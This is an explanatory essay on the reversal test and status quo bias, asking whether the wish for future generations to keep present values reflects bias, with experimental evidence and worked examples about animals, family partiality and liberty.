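# Status quo bias, the reversal test and the wish to preserve present values

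## What is the reversal test, and what is value preservation?

The reversal test is a method in applied ethics for checking whether someone who opposes a change has a good reason or merely prefers things as they are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord introduced it in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about technologies that might one day make people more intelligent. To apply the test, one asks someone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. A person who opposes both changes must think that no nearby level is better than the present one, and ought to be able to explain why.

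Opinions about the values of future generations seem to follow this pattern. Most people in a liberal country, for example, would probably dislike a future whose inhabitants cared far more about individual liberty than we do, to the point of tolerating a good deal of neglect and disorder for its sake, and would also dislike one whose inhabitants hardly cared about it. Much the same is true of loyalty to family, respect for tradition, concern for animals and nearly any other value a person holds. Anyone who answers this way about every value seems to regard the present mix as close to ideal, even though people in other centuries held very different mixes and many of them were presumably just as content with theirs. Under the reversal test, this is a reason to suspect status quo bias.

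It is unclear whether the suspicion of status quo bias is fair. People judge other values by the values they already have, so they might prefer their own even if they had no attachment to the present as such. The answer depends largely on what the reversal test establishes and on what people want when they want their values to last.

### Definitions of status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, the existing state of affairs. They exclude preferences that come from emotional attachment. Someone who has grown fond of a mug may not be making a mistake by declining to swap it for a bar of chocolate. Bostrom and Ord hold ethical judgements about consequences to a stricter standard, because these judgements aim to find what would be best overall, and a personal liking for the way things are does not show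 what that is.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2015) defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo. That it is the status quo must be one of the person's motives, but need not be the only one. A good sign of the bias is that the person would lose the preference on learning that the favoured option was not the status quo. Nebel's opening example is the Coca-Cola Company's decision in 1985 to replace its drink with a sweeter formula that had done much better in blind tastings. American customers objected to the loss of the old drink rather than the taste of the new one. Nebel's definition does not require the bias to be irrational, and he argues that it is sometimes fully rational.

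A third definition, in Caviola and colleagues' *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (2014), falls between these two. It describes a tendency to prefer the current state even when a change would lead to better expected outcomes. Under this definition the bias is harmful, though not explicitly irrational.

The choice of definition matters more for values than for soft drinks. On Bostrom and Ord's definition, calling the wish to preserve present values a status quo bias means calling it irrational, which assumes the very point in dispute. Nebel's definition lets us ask first whether people favour their values because those values are current, and then, separately, whether there is anything wrong with doing so.

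### How the test works

The reversal test applies to any parameter, meaning a quantity that can be increased or decreased. Suppose someone thinks a proposed change in a parameter would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask us to consider changing the same parameter in the opposite direction. If this person thinks that would also be bad overall, it is up to them to explain why no change in the parameter could improve matters. If they cannot, we have reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

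The reversal test relies on the idea of a local optimum, a level of a parameter from which every small change makes things worse. Let V(x) be the goodness of the consequences when the parameter is at x. At almost every level that is not a local optimum, the slope of V is not zero, so for a small enough step h either V(x + h) or V(x − h) is greater than V(x). Someone who holds that a small step in either direction would make things worse is therefore claiming that the present level is a local optimum. A parameter with a wide range of possible levels usually has few local optima, and it would be quite a coincidence if the present level happened to be one.

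If something has been steering a parameter towards a local optimum, it is no coincidence that the present level is near one. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room near the temperature its owner likes best, so the owner can reasonably want the room neither warmer nor colder. The strength of the reversal test therefore depends on how the present level came about, which matters a great deal for values.

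The size of the change also matters. Suppose the best level of some parameter is 60, the present level is 50, and things get steadily worse with distance from 60. A step of 5 upwards is an improvement, but a jump of 30 in either direction is a loss, since both 80 and 20 are further from 60 than 50 is. Someone can therefore reject both jumps without claiming that 50 is the best level. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test tends to be less conclusive for very large changes, because a local optimum is less surprising in a wide interval than in a narrow one. The puzzle about future values, as most people would first put it, concerns futures with *much* more or *much* less of some value. Disliking both is weak evidence of status quo bias. The test has more force against someone who also objects to slightly more and slightly less.

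### The example of human intelligence

Bostrom and Ord's example is a medically safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Critics had predicted that smarter people would get bored more quickly, compete harder or invent more dangerous weapons, and that inequality would grow if only some people could have the treatment. Some doubted there would be any benefit if everyone improved together. Bostrom and Ord respond by asking whether it would be good to use a safe method to *lower* intelligence, a question they admit is somewhat counterintuitive.

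Bostrom and Ord expect the great majority of critics to say no. Practically everyone would think it foolish to eat lead paint to become a little less clever. But a critic who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence has to believe that it is already at a local optimum for society, and few critics had offered any reason to believe this. Bostrom and Ord find the same gap in *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council expressed many reservations about extending the human life span, said that it would not favour shortening it either, and denied that the present average was ideal. They think the council should have given an argument for keeping the present average.

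A defender of the status quo can try to supply such an argument, and Bostrom and Ord consider four:

- The argument from evolutionary adaptation is that natural selection may already have brought a trait to its best level, as it plausibly has with the size of the heart relative to the body.
- The argument from transition costs is that the move itself may cost more than the better state is worth, which could justify the United States in keeping its customary units even if the metric system is superior.
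- The argument from risk is that the possible losses from a change may outweigh the possible gains, even if the present level is probably not the best one.
- The argument from person-affecting ethics is that we ought to benefit people who exist or will exist whatever we do, which gives us no general reason to create different people with better lives.

They think all four fail for intelligence. Our ancestors on the savanna had no use for numeracy or literacy, so natural selection could have done little to adapt the mind to modern life. The burdens of transition would come once, while the benefits would last. Greater intelligence would bring risks but also help people foresee and counter other risks. Parents who want capable children, or who hope for good care in old age, have person-affecting reasons to favour it.

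Only the argument from evolutionary adaptation implies that the present state is better than the nearby alternatives. People who argue from transition costs or risk can accept that a nearby state may be better and still object that the change would be too burdensome or too dangerous. A person can therefore meet the reversal test without claiming that the present is the best available state. Bostrom and Ord devised a second version, the double reversal test, largely to deal with such replies.

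### A burden of proof

Bostrom and Ord say that failing the reversal test gives us reason to suspect that a person is biased, though it does not show that they are. They describe cases in which there are good reasons to keep the status quo. For instance, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and the cost of replacing clothes, buildings and vehicles that suit the present range of heights is a good reason to leave height alone.

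Nebel restates the test to cover preferences as well as judgements about consequences. He calls it a good but fallible guide, since failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for status quo bias. He also sorts the explanations a person might give for preferring the status quo. Transition costs, uncertainty and the effort of deciding often count in favour of staying put. For example, a cyclist who always takes the same route across town may know that a better one exists but not want to work it out every morning. Critics of status quo bias give no weight to other considerations, such as a thing's mere age, the resources already sunk in it, or being able to keep it by doing nothing. Some of these verdicts are open to dispute, and Nebel himself disputes one by arguing that the existence of a valuable thing can matter.

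In places Bostrom and Ord go further than their official wording and infer that if a person's considered judgement changes after they take the test, bias had affected the earlier judgement. That seems too quick, because the question about lowering intelligence might remind the person of a benefit of intelligence they had overlooked, and correcting an oversight is different from overcoming a bias. Steve Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also argues that Bostrom and Ord need to say more clearly what burden the test imposes, that they missed one way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they supposed.

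### From enhancement to values

Bostrom and Ord wrote about changes to human capacities and did not discuss whether future people should share our values. Applying the test to values extends their argument, but they leave room for this by saying that the test applies in principle to any proposed change in a continuous parameter. They come nearest to the subject when they discuss how much control parents should have over their children's traits. Under the test, someone who thinks more parental influence would be bad should say whether less would be good. The political philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think less would be good, so Bostrom and Ord think he may well pass the test.

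*Value preservation* is the aim that future agents hold values close to those held now. Its advocates usually oppose *value drift*, a change in a population's values over time that nobody directs. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, the economist Robin Hanson gives one reason why people fear such change more than other mental damage. Further experience may repair a false belief or a lost ability, but people whose deep values have changed will not want to change them back.

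*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values is fixed for a very long time. *Value lock-in* (2022), a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it more strongly as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this definition leaves out an important case, in which rulers could change their values but never do. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which lock-in comes in degrees and happens at a particular time. Before that time, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it.

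People can try to preserve a value without locking it in, as parents do when they teach their children to be honest. Lock-in can also happen to values that nobody alive today holds. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), distinguishes two routes to lock-in. A single immortal power might take over the world and impose its stable values, which is the danger MacAskill stresses in connection with advanced AI. Or, in a stable universe, long competition might make the fittest values the most common, without anyone having chosen them.

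### Three different wishes

People who say they want their values to survive may want any of three things. They may want future people to share their values. They may want the future to be good by the standard of those values. Or they may want particular things they value now, such as a language, a forest or a religious practice, to continue to exist.

The wish for future people to share our values is easy to confuse with the wish for a good future, because shared values are a natural means to a good future. In *Value Deathism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argues that if the values of future agents change, whether suddenly or gradually, nobody will be shaping the future according to ours, and it will fall far short of what it could have been. He was replying to Hanson and to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Hanson thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants to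 depart from our values as we have departed from our ancestors'. One reader asked those on Nesov's side whether they cared more that future people share their values or that someone actually fulfil those values.

Our descendants could share our values without living in a world that is good by those values, and vice versa. They might agree with us about everything and still live in misery after wars and bad harvests. Or they might protect the rainforest because they believe that gods live in it, which would give a present-day ecologist much of what she hoped for, though they would share few of her reasons. Nesov's argument assumes that people with different values will rarely happen to produce outcomes we want. This is plausible for values very distant from ours, but less obviously so for values close to ours.

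The wish that existing things survive is different again. A person may want an old cathedral to stand even if a finer building could replace it. A future full of finer buildings would not satisfy that wish, even if it better met the person's general standards of beauty. Nebel's defence of status quo bias rests on a preference of this kind.

The reversal test applies most directly to the wish for shared values, because a population can give more or less weight to liberty or tradition. The wish for a good future doesn't involve a preference for the present, since someone can hold it while thinking that today's world is very bad by their own standards. The test applies to them only if they also think that keeping people's values where they are is the best way to improve the world. The cathedral has no obvious quantity to raise or lower, so it is hard to say what the reverse of losing it would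 be.

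## Do people favour values because they are current?

If people favour an option because it is the status quo, their preferences should change when a different option becomes the status quo. Researchers have tested this many times with investments, jobs and household goods. They cannot randomly assign people's deepest values, so the evidence about values is less direct. Much of it concerns what people expect to happen rather than what they want.

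### Choices between ordinary options

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. Each question described a decision and offered two, three or four options. In the neutral version all the options were new, and in the other versions one of them was already in place. For example, some students imagined inheriting money to invest, while others imagined inheriting shares in a particular company, which they could exchange for other investments at no significant cost.

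In one question, students chose how to divide a road safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. Among those given no existing budget, 18 per cent chose to spend 70 per cent on cars and 30 per cent on highways. Among those told that this was the current split, 52 per cent chose it. When a different split was current, 16 per cent chose the 70/30 split. The groups were small, but most of the other options showed the same pattern.

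Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised their results in a formula. If a share *n* of people choose an option when no option is presented as the status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*n* choose it when another option is. Being the status quo therefore raises an option's share from 50 to about 59 per cent, or from 10 to about 25 per cent. More popular options gain less, and the bias was weaker where people had stronger preferences. Most people hold their moral values more firmly than their opinions on highway spending, so the effect on values may well be smaller.

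In the question most like the reversal test, students had to choose a quantity. They played a water commissioner dividing a scarce supply between a town and its farmers. Each read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought. Their own allocations to the town averaged 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. The earlier figure clearly influenced them, but few treated it as ideal when it was very low or very high. Only 6 per cent of those who started from 300,000 kept to it, and about three quarters of those who started from 100,000 gave the town more. A bias of this size would distort people's view of the best level without persuading them that the present level is best. Someone who objects to every small change in present values is much more attached to the status quo than these students were, and may have another reason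 for it.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated some of these experiments online with American adults, after preregistering their methods. They asked 311 people two of the original questions and, a year later, asked another 316 people four questions. The bias appeared in the questions about the road-safety budget, investments and jobs at different colleges. It was weak or absent when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered.

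The car question differs from the others in ways that might explain this. To change the colour, the buyer only has to tell the dealer, and she knows what she will get. Changing jobs usually means moving house and making new friends, and people may have taken this into account even though the question did not mention it. Xiao and colleagues suggest this explanation but had no data to test it. They also point out that most people know which colours they like, so the status quo is less likely to influence them.

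Both explanations make it harder to draw conclusions about values. People's preferences among values are often as firm as their preferences among colours. A slow change over many generations would put little burden on any one person, but it would be far more uncertain than a change of job, which is an ordinary reason for caution.

### Living with the status quo

The students in these experiments only imagined the status quo, whereas people have lived with their values for years. *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) studied households' choices about the reliability of their electricity supply, which they had long experienced. *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes two groups of Californian customers from that study, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including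 the one it already had.

| Group | Chose their own service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable service | 60.2% | 5.7%, at a 30% lower price |
| Unreliable service | 58.3% | 5.8%, at a 30% higher price |

The two groups resemble two societies with different values, each content with its own. But the households may have adapted to the service they had. Kahneman and colleagues concede that people with frequent power cuts might have learned to cope with them, or found that they made dinner by candlelight romantic. They would then have good reason to keep the cheaper service. Adaptation would be even harder to rule out for values, because people who grow up in a society learn its standards along with its habits.

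Kahneman and colleagues reply that adaptation cannot explain the imaginary choices, or the experiments in which people demand more for a mug they have just received than others will pay for it. They also describe an experiment by George Loewenstein and Kahneman in which half of a class of 63 students received pens and the others received a token for an unspecified gift. All the students then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of those who already had a pen, 56 per cent chose the pen, compared with 24 per cent of the others. Yet the owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the other students did. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the main effect of owning something is to make giving it up painful. This is an example of *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

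If people feel this way about their values, they could resist a change without thinking the new values are worse. Their resistance would be a bias in Bostrom and Ord's sense only if they took their reluctance as evidence that the change was bad.

Bostrom and Ord admit that bias is hard to prove and that each of these findings could have another explanation. They rely on the evidence as a whole, and note that further experiments have ruled out many alternative explanations, such as the effort of thinking about a change. This is a reasonable case that status quo bias is common, but a weaker case that it accounts for any particular moral opinion.

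### Old and existing practices

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move because it stood on a coal deposit. The government offered to rebuild it in a similar valley nearby, and planners suggested scores of layouts. The townspeople chose one very similar to the old town's, with its winding streets. Samuelson and Zeckhauser count this as status quo bias, since the old layout had developed without a plan and was probably inefficient. But people about to lose their town had an obvious reason to want the new one to resemble it.

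Some psychologists think people also treat a thing's mere existence or age as a sign that it is good. They call these tendencies *existence bias* and *longevity bias*. Newswise's *Longer is Better?* summarises five experiments by Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall, in which people thought better of a policy, a medical practice, a painting or a tree the longer it had supposedly existed.

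Age can be a sensible guide to quality. A medical practice that has lasted for centuries has at least not been harmful enough for doctors to abandon it. People may also value age for its own sake, as in a tree or a painting. Neither reason justifies thinking a moral rule is correct because it is old, although a society that has long lived by a rule has some evidence about its effects.

Crandall and other colleagues applied the idea to a moral question, the use of torture. According to *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), a blog post by a researcher who studies the same subject, they found that people accepted torture more readily when they read that soldiers had already been using it than when they read that it was new. This comes closer than the experiments on goods to showing that moral judgements depend on the status quo. But people might have assumed that someone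 in authority had approved an established practice, or that it had proved useful. The experiment also tested judgements of one practice, not the values behind them. Someone who learns that torture is already happening may tolerate it more but still care about cruelty as much as before.

People sometimes defend a moral view by pointing to what has been usual. The psychologists Tworek and Cimpian cite a remark in the US Supreme Court's 2015 case on same-sex marriage that appealed to what societies around the world had done for millennia. They observe that slavery and child labour were also common throughout history. Blanchar and Eidelman found in *Implications of Longevity Bias for Explaining, Evaluating, and Responding to Social Inequality* that people who are more inclined to equate age with goodness also tend to see social inequality as more legitimate. This is a correlation, so a generally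 conservative outlook might account for both.

Longevity bias is a poor explanation of the wish to preserve present values. It favours old values, and many present values are recent. A person with a strong longevity bias would probably want to return to an earlier view of marriage rather than preserve the current one. The bias also does not seem to be universal. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change showed signs of both biases, while people who accept change rated long-standing or widespread things less favourably. Longevity bias does not explain why someone who welcomes change in general may still hope that future people will care about equality.

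### Predictions about one's own values

People might also favour their present values because they think those values have finished developing. For *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) recruited 2,717 volunteers aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme about happiness. They asked the volunteers how important ten values, such as hedonism, success and security, were to them. Some volunteers then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared the changes that people of one age predicted with the changes that people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories, since both concerned the same decade of life.

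People predicted that they would change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. The difference was smaller among older people but still present in those over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people believe they have finally become the person they will be for the rest of their lives. Someone who thinks this way might regard any later change in values as a departure from a finished state.

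The difference could instead come from memory, if people exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues addressed this for personality, which they had studied in a separate sample. They compared their results with an American survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher number means less change, the figure was 0.52 for the survey, 0.51 for remembered change in their own sample and 0.65 for predicted change. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the survey used a completely different personality questionnaire, and that the researchers did not address the problem of memory in the study of values.

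Personality may also be a poor guide to values. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) compares laypeople's beliefs about how people change with data that track individuals over time. On its measure of net change, people typically underestimated change in 90 per cent of comparisons for personality, but in only 14 per cent for self and identity. It is not obvious whether values are more like personality or more like self and identity.

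Another objection is that people may expect to change without knowing how. Suppose a woman rates security at 5 out of 7 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 4 or 6 in ten years. Her best guess is 5, so she will appear to predict no change, although she is sure there will be some. The science writer David Berreby reports a similar argument by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg about people's tastes. A person can reasonably predict that their favourite food, music, hobby, holiday and best friend will each stay the same, and still expect something to change. To deal with this problem, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person, or would change, over ten years. They again predicted less change than they remembered, but this question was not specifically about values.

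Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, studied the direction in which people expect their values to change. Across four studies, 934 participants rated their values in the past, present and future. In the first study, 124 British undergraduates expected to care more in future about helpfulness and equality, about wealth and power, and about adventure and creativity, even though people who come to care more about power usually come to care less about equality. They clearly expected a smaller rise in future than they remembered from the past only for values such as helpfulness and equality. The students did not think their values had finished developing, but they were about 21 on average and had more reason than most people to expect changes.

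Jarrett reports that Quoidbach and colleagues explained their results partly by suggesting that most people find their own personalities attractive, and so may be reluctant to imagine them changing. He is sceptical, because many people are full of self-doubt. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019) similarly considers whether British participants may be motivated to see their current selves as the best, with little room for improvement. People who thought this about their values would believe they were at a local optimum, and the reversal test would be a fair challenge to them.

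However, people can expect to keep their present values without preferring to. A man may expect that he will always care about money, for example, and wish he cared less. And someone who worries about losing her values must think that they could change, so she has at most a weak form of the illusion.

### Other people's values

The wish to preserve values over centuries is mostly about other people. Jarrett notes that it is unclear whether the end of history illusion extends to predictions about others, or about human culture. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) found that people tend to expect others' views to move towards their own. This could be wishful thinking, but people who believe their views are correct may reasonably hope that others will come to see this.

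People with this expectation look forward to a change in the values around them, but they want to preserve their own values, which may differ a good deal from those of their society. A vegetarian who hopes that everyone will eventually give up meat wants the average concern for animals to rise and then stay high. She favours this change, so the reversal test gives no reason to suspect her of bias towards her society's present values. If she thinks that both a little more and a little less concern than *her own* would be bad, the test can still be applied to that view.

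Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) studied the belief that morality is declining. People who believe this would welcome a change back towards the past, so they can easily pass the reversal test. The belief may be about behaviour more than values, because someone who complains that people have become less honest may assume that those people still know honesty is good. Still, people who hold the belief are more critical of the morality around them than a strong status quo bias would lead us to expect.

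### An experiment on future values

The experiments on choices varied which option was current, but the options were budgets, jobs and cars. The studies of people's values measured memories and predictions, not preferences. None of this work shows whether people would think better of the values a society holds centuries from now merely because those values are current today.

Following the same people for decades would not show whether they favour their values because those values are current. Suppose a woman at 30 prefers the values she has then, and at 50 prefers the somewhat different values she has by then. Status quo bias would explain this, but so would her judging by the values she holds at each age.

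An experiment could separate these explanations by varying a society's current values without changing the participants' own values. Researchers would first measure how much weight each participant gives to, for example, individual liberty compared with duties to family. Participants would then read about an invented country and three levels of concern for liberty it might have in 300 years. Everyone would read the same three descriptions of life, one for each level. For each participant, the researchers would pick one level at random and present it as the country's current level, except in one group that would read nothing about the present. Participants would rate how good each future would be and say whether they would support a policy of keeping the present level.

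If people judge only by their own values, a participant who cares moderately about liberty should prefer the middle level whichever level is current. If people rate the same level higher when it is current, they favour it at least partly because it is the status quo. Researchers should ask participants which policy they prefer as well as how they rate each level, because the students with pens preferred to keep them without rating them any higher.

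The description would have to rule out the ordinary reasons for leaving things alone. Participants would read that any change would be gradual and voluntary, and that the present level had arisen recently by accident and had not been tested over time. Another group could read that it had lasted a thousand years, to test for longevity bias. The three levels should be close together, since the reversal test is less conclusive for large changes.

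People may care little about an invented country, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with the participants' own. Most people do not know exactly how much their compatriots value liberty, and survey results vary with the wording of the question, so the researchers could show each group a different genuine result and the wording used. Attachment would be an unlikely explanation if people favoured the current level even in the invented country, but a likely one if they did so only for their own. Even then, the experiment could not show whether attachment was a good reason for wanting those values to last.

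## What does the test say about a particular value?

An experiment of this kind could reveal a tendency in a group of people, but anyone can also use the reversal test to question one person about a single value. One way to express a value as a quantity that can go up or down is to ask how much of one thing people would give up for another. The three examples below do this with imaginary people and figures.

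### Concern for animals

Suppose people in some country would pay, on average, 20 per cent more for meat from animals that had lived well. Erik thinks society would be better if the figure were 22 per cent, because fewer animals would suffer at little cost to anyone. He thinks 18 per cent would be worse. He doesn't have to explain why 20 per cent is the best level, because he doesn't believe it is. If Erik worries about the values of future people, he worries that they will care too little about animals, as he thinks people today already do.

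A farmer who thinks concern for animals has gone too far, and would prefer 18 per cent, passes the test just as Erik does. So does someone who thinks all three levels are about equally good. The test therefore can't show which of them is right.

Erik could have a different bias. Bostrom and Ord expected their opponents to accuse them of favouring the new. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias*, uses "progress bias" to mean the various causes of unwarranted optimism about science and technology. Erik's optimism concerns morals, but he could go wrong in a similar way, for example by forgetting how higher meat prices would affect poor families. The reversal test would not expose this mistake, but Hofmann proposes a separate test for progress bias.

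### Partiality to family

Most people would help a brother or sister before a stranger, unless the stranger's need was much greater. Suppose that in Maria's country the stranger's need has to be about ten times as great. Maria thinks it would be bad if the figure fell to nine, because families would become less close. She also thinks it would be bad if it rose to eleven, because people would give more jobs to their cousins and less help to strangers.

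Both of Maria's reasons are sensible, but they don't explain why ten is the best figure. They show that too little partiality and too much are both harmful, which would be equally true if the best figure were five or twenty. At nine, families would be slightly less close and strangers would get slightly more help. Maria has to explain why that loss to families would be greater than the gain to strangers, and why, as soon as the figure goes above ten, the loss to strangers would be greater than the gain to families. If she can't, there is some reason to suspect status quo bias.

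Maria might decide on reflection that nine would be a slight improvement after all. Or she might say that she can't tell, and so withdraw her claim that nine would be worse, though she may still be wary of a change whose effects she can't foresee. She might also say that the country's laws and customs suit the present figure, so any change would cause trouble. Or she might say that long experience has brought the figure close to the best one. Whether that is true depends on how values change.

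The wording of the test determines whether the trouble of changing is a good enough reason not to change. According to the Alignment Forum page *reversal test*, a person passes by welcoming the opposite change or by having strong reasons to expect that the present level is at least locally the best. Maria would fail this version if her only reason were the trouble of changing, but Bostrom and Ord would accept that reason if the trouble were great enough. Their version is fairer, since a person can sensibly decline a change when the trouble outweighs the benefit. The difference illustrates why Clarke wants a clearer account of the burden of proof.

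Some critics object that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it, and that defenders of the status quo should bear no burden at all. But most changes in values happen without anyone proposing them. Maria doesn't need to justify living by her values. She needs a reason only if she claims that society would be worse with slightly different ones, and anyone who claims it would be better needs one too.

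### Liberty and community

Suppose a town may stop people from building on their own land only if the neighbours would gain at least twice as much as the owner would lose. Raising this ratio would give more weight to individual liberty, and lowering it would give more weight to the community. A keen liberal might prefer a ratio of 2.2 and a keen communitarian 1.8, and both would pass the reversal test. Tomas rejects both changes and says that a good society balances liberty against community.

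An appeal to balance explains why the best level probably lies between the extremes. It gives no reason to set the level at two, since people in a town with a figure of three could make the same appeal. Tomas would have a better answer if he could point to something that had adjusted the figure, such as the council responding to decades of complaints from owners and neighbours.

He might also find that he has no single opinion about liberty. Perhaps he thinks owners should have more freedom to build but less freedom to play loud music at night. If someone asks whether he wants "more liberty", he may think of the noise and say no. If they ask about "less liberty", he may think of the planning office and say no again. A vague question can thus make someone who wants change on both issues look attached to the status quo, so it is better to ask about building and noise separately.

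### Preserving values in general

People who hope that future generations will share our values rarely go through those values one at a time. If they did, they would probably get mixed results. Maria's answers might look like this:

| Value | A little more | A little less | Her explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for animals | Better | Worse | None needed | Passes, and wants a change |
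| Respect for tradition | Worse | Better | None needed | Passes, and wants a change |
| Liberty against community | Worse | Worse | Property law and contracts rely on the present balance | Depends on how costly a change would be |
| Partiality to family | Worse | Worse | Only that extremes are harmful | Some reason to suspect bias |

Maria wants future people to differ from us about animals and tradition. When she says she wants present values to last, she may be thinking mainly of the values she would be sorry to lose. Her answer about family doesn't show that her whole attitude is biased, nor does her wish for better treatment of animals clear her of bias about family.

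Someone who rejects small changes in every value has more to explain. Suppose each of ten values had a one in five chance of being so close to its best level that a small step either way would do harm. If the values were independent, the chance that all ten were this close would be (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The one in five is arbitrary, and values that developed together are not independent, so the real chance could be much higher. But a person who thinks the whole set is right still needs to explain how it came to be right.

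A person could also admit that most present values are imperfect and still want to keep them all, because they think undirected change would probably make things worse.

### Do values meet the conditions of the test?

Bostrom and Ord designed the test for continuous parameters. The figures in the examples make values look more precise than they are. People who would pay 20 per cent more for meat from well-kept animals might pay nothing extra for well-kept fish. An average also doesn't show how people differ. The average could rise from 20 to 22 per cent because everyone came to care slightly more, or because a tenth of the population came to care enough to pay 40 per cent extra. Erik might welcome the first change but fear that the second would divide the country.

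Some values are already at one end of their range. Nearly everyone now thinks slavery is never acceptable, so the only possible change is towards tolerating some of it. A person who rejects that change has rejected every possible change, but this is no sign of bias. It is no great coincidence if an end point is the best level, because things may keep getting better all the way to it.

The test is also limited to claims about consequences. Maria might say that she owes her brother more than she owes a stranger, whatever the effects on society. That is a claim about duty, so the test doesn't apply to it. The test does apply if she adds that society would go badly were people to feel this duty less strongly. Bostrom and Ord recommend using it on such claims even within arguments that are mainly about duty. Similarly, Erik would presumably object if a government raised concern for animals by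 lying to schoolchildren. To find out what he thinks of the new level of concern itself, one should ask him to imagine that people reached it through ordinary persuasion.

Consequences are good or bad only by some standard. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. They argue that the tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as literature, music and humour. Clarke replies that the cleverer creatures would probably live longer, but that there is no good reason to think they would be happier. He points out that people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. Someone who cares most about art and someone who cares most about happiness could agree on all these facts and still disagree about the change. Judging a change is even harder when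 it is a change in values, because people judge other values by their own.

Finally, the change must be small. A step from ten to nine or eleven is small enough, but fears about the distant future usually concern much larger changes.

A small change to a value might lead to larger ones. *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano 2018) discusses using drugs and other technology to improve people's moral dispositions. Fabiano imagines a man called Steve who thinks all violence is wrong and takes a pill to become less aggressive. The pill makes him disapprove of violence even more, so he takes another. Eventually Steve believes that no number of happy lives could make up for the violence on Earth, and he favours human extinction. At the start, he would never have taken a pill that led straight to this view. Fabiano argues that such changes would also be hard to undo, since a man who has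 come to hate violence will not want to become more aggressive.

Changes without drugs might also reinforce themselves, if parents who felt slightly more strongly about something taught their children to feel more strongly still. Someone could then reasonably oppose a small change in either direction, for fear of where it would lead, without thinking the present level ideal. But if every small change led to an extreme, ordinary fluctuations in opinion would probably have produced one long ago, so a value that has stayed at roughly the same level for generations is unlikely to be that unstable. The worry is more plausible for a new and powerful method of changing people than for the gradual influence of parents and neighbours.

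### Values that depend on one another

Critics have objected that a human being is not a collection of parameters that one can adjust separately. The essay *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) makes a related point about the test. Features of minds and societies affect one another, so someone who examines them one at a time may miss what an established pattern does as a whole, and may discover its benefits only after a change has destroyed them.

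Fabiano describes research that gives this objection some support. Groups whose members cooperate closely tend to cooperate least with other groups. People who show little favouritism towards their own group are mostly individualists, who care about their own gains, and people who cooperate readily with everyone are rare. He concludes that trying to reduce only favouritism would probably reduce cooperation too. Much of this research concerned groups in general, so it may not hold for families. But it suggests that the people in Maria's country would not necessarily become more generous to strangers if they became less devoted to their relatives.

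Fabiano also considers the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument that living things consist largely of separate modules, so altering one need not disturb the others. He answers that moral thinking draws on many brain systems and is unusually interconnected. But he is mainly concerned with technological changes to fundamental traits and regards conventional ways of improving people's morals as safe, so his argument is a weaker objection to slow changes that come from upbringing and debate.

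Interdependence can make the simple form of the test fail. Suppose old people in Maria's country rely partly on their families and partly on public care. Family partiality and public care each stand at 50 points, and a total of 100 is just enough. Each point that family partiality falls adds 1 to the overall score, because society becomes fairer. Each point that the total is above or below 100 subtracts 2, because either the country wastes money on care old people don't need or they go without help.

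| Family partiality | Public care | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 50 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| 51 | 50 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| 50 | 49 or 51 | −2 |
| 49 | 51 | 1 − 0 = +1 |

Changing only one quantity makes things worse, so Maria is right to reject both a small increase and a small decrease in family partiality. But the present combination is not the best one, because the country would gain if family partiality fell by a point and public care rose by one.

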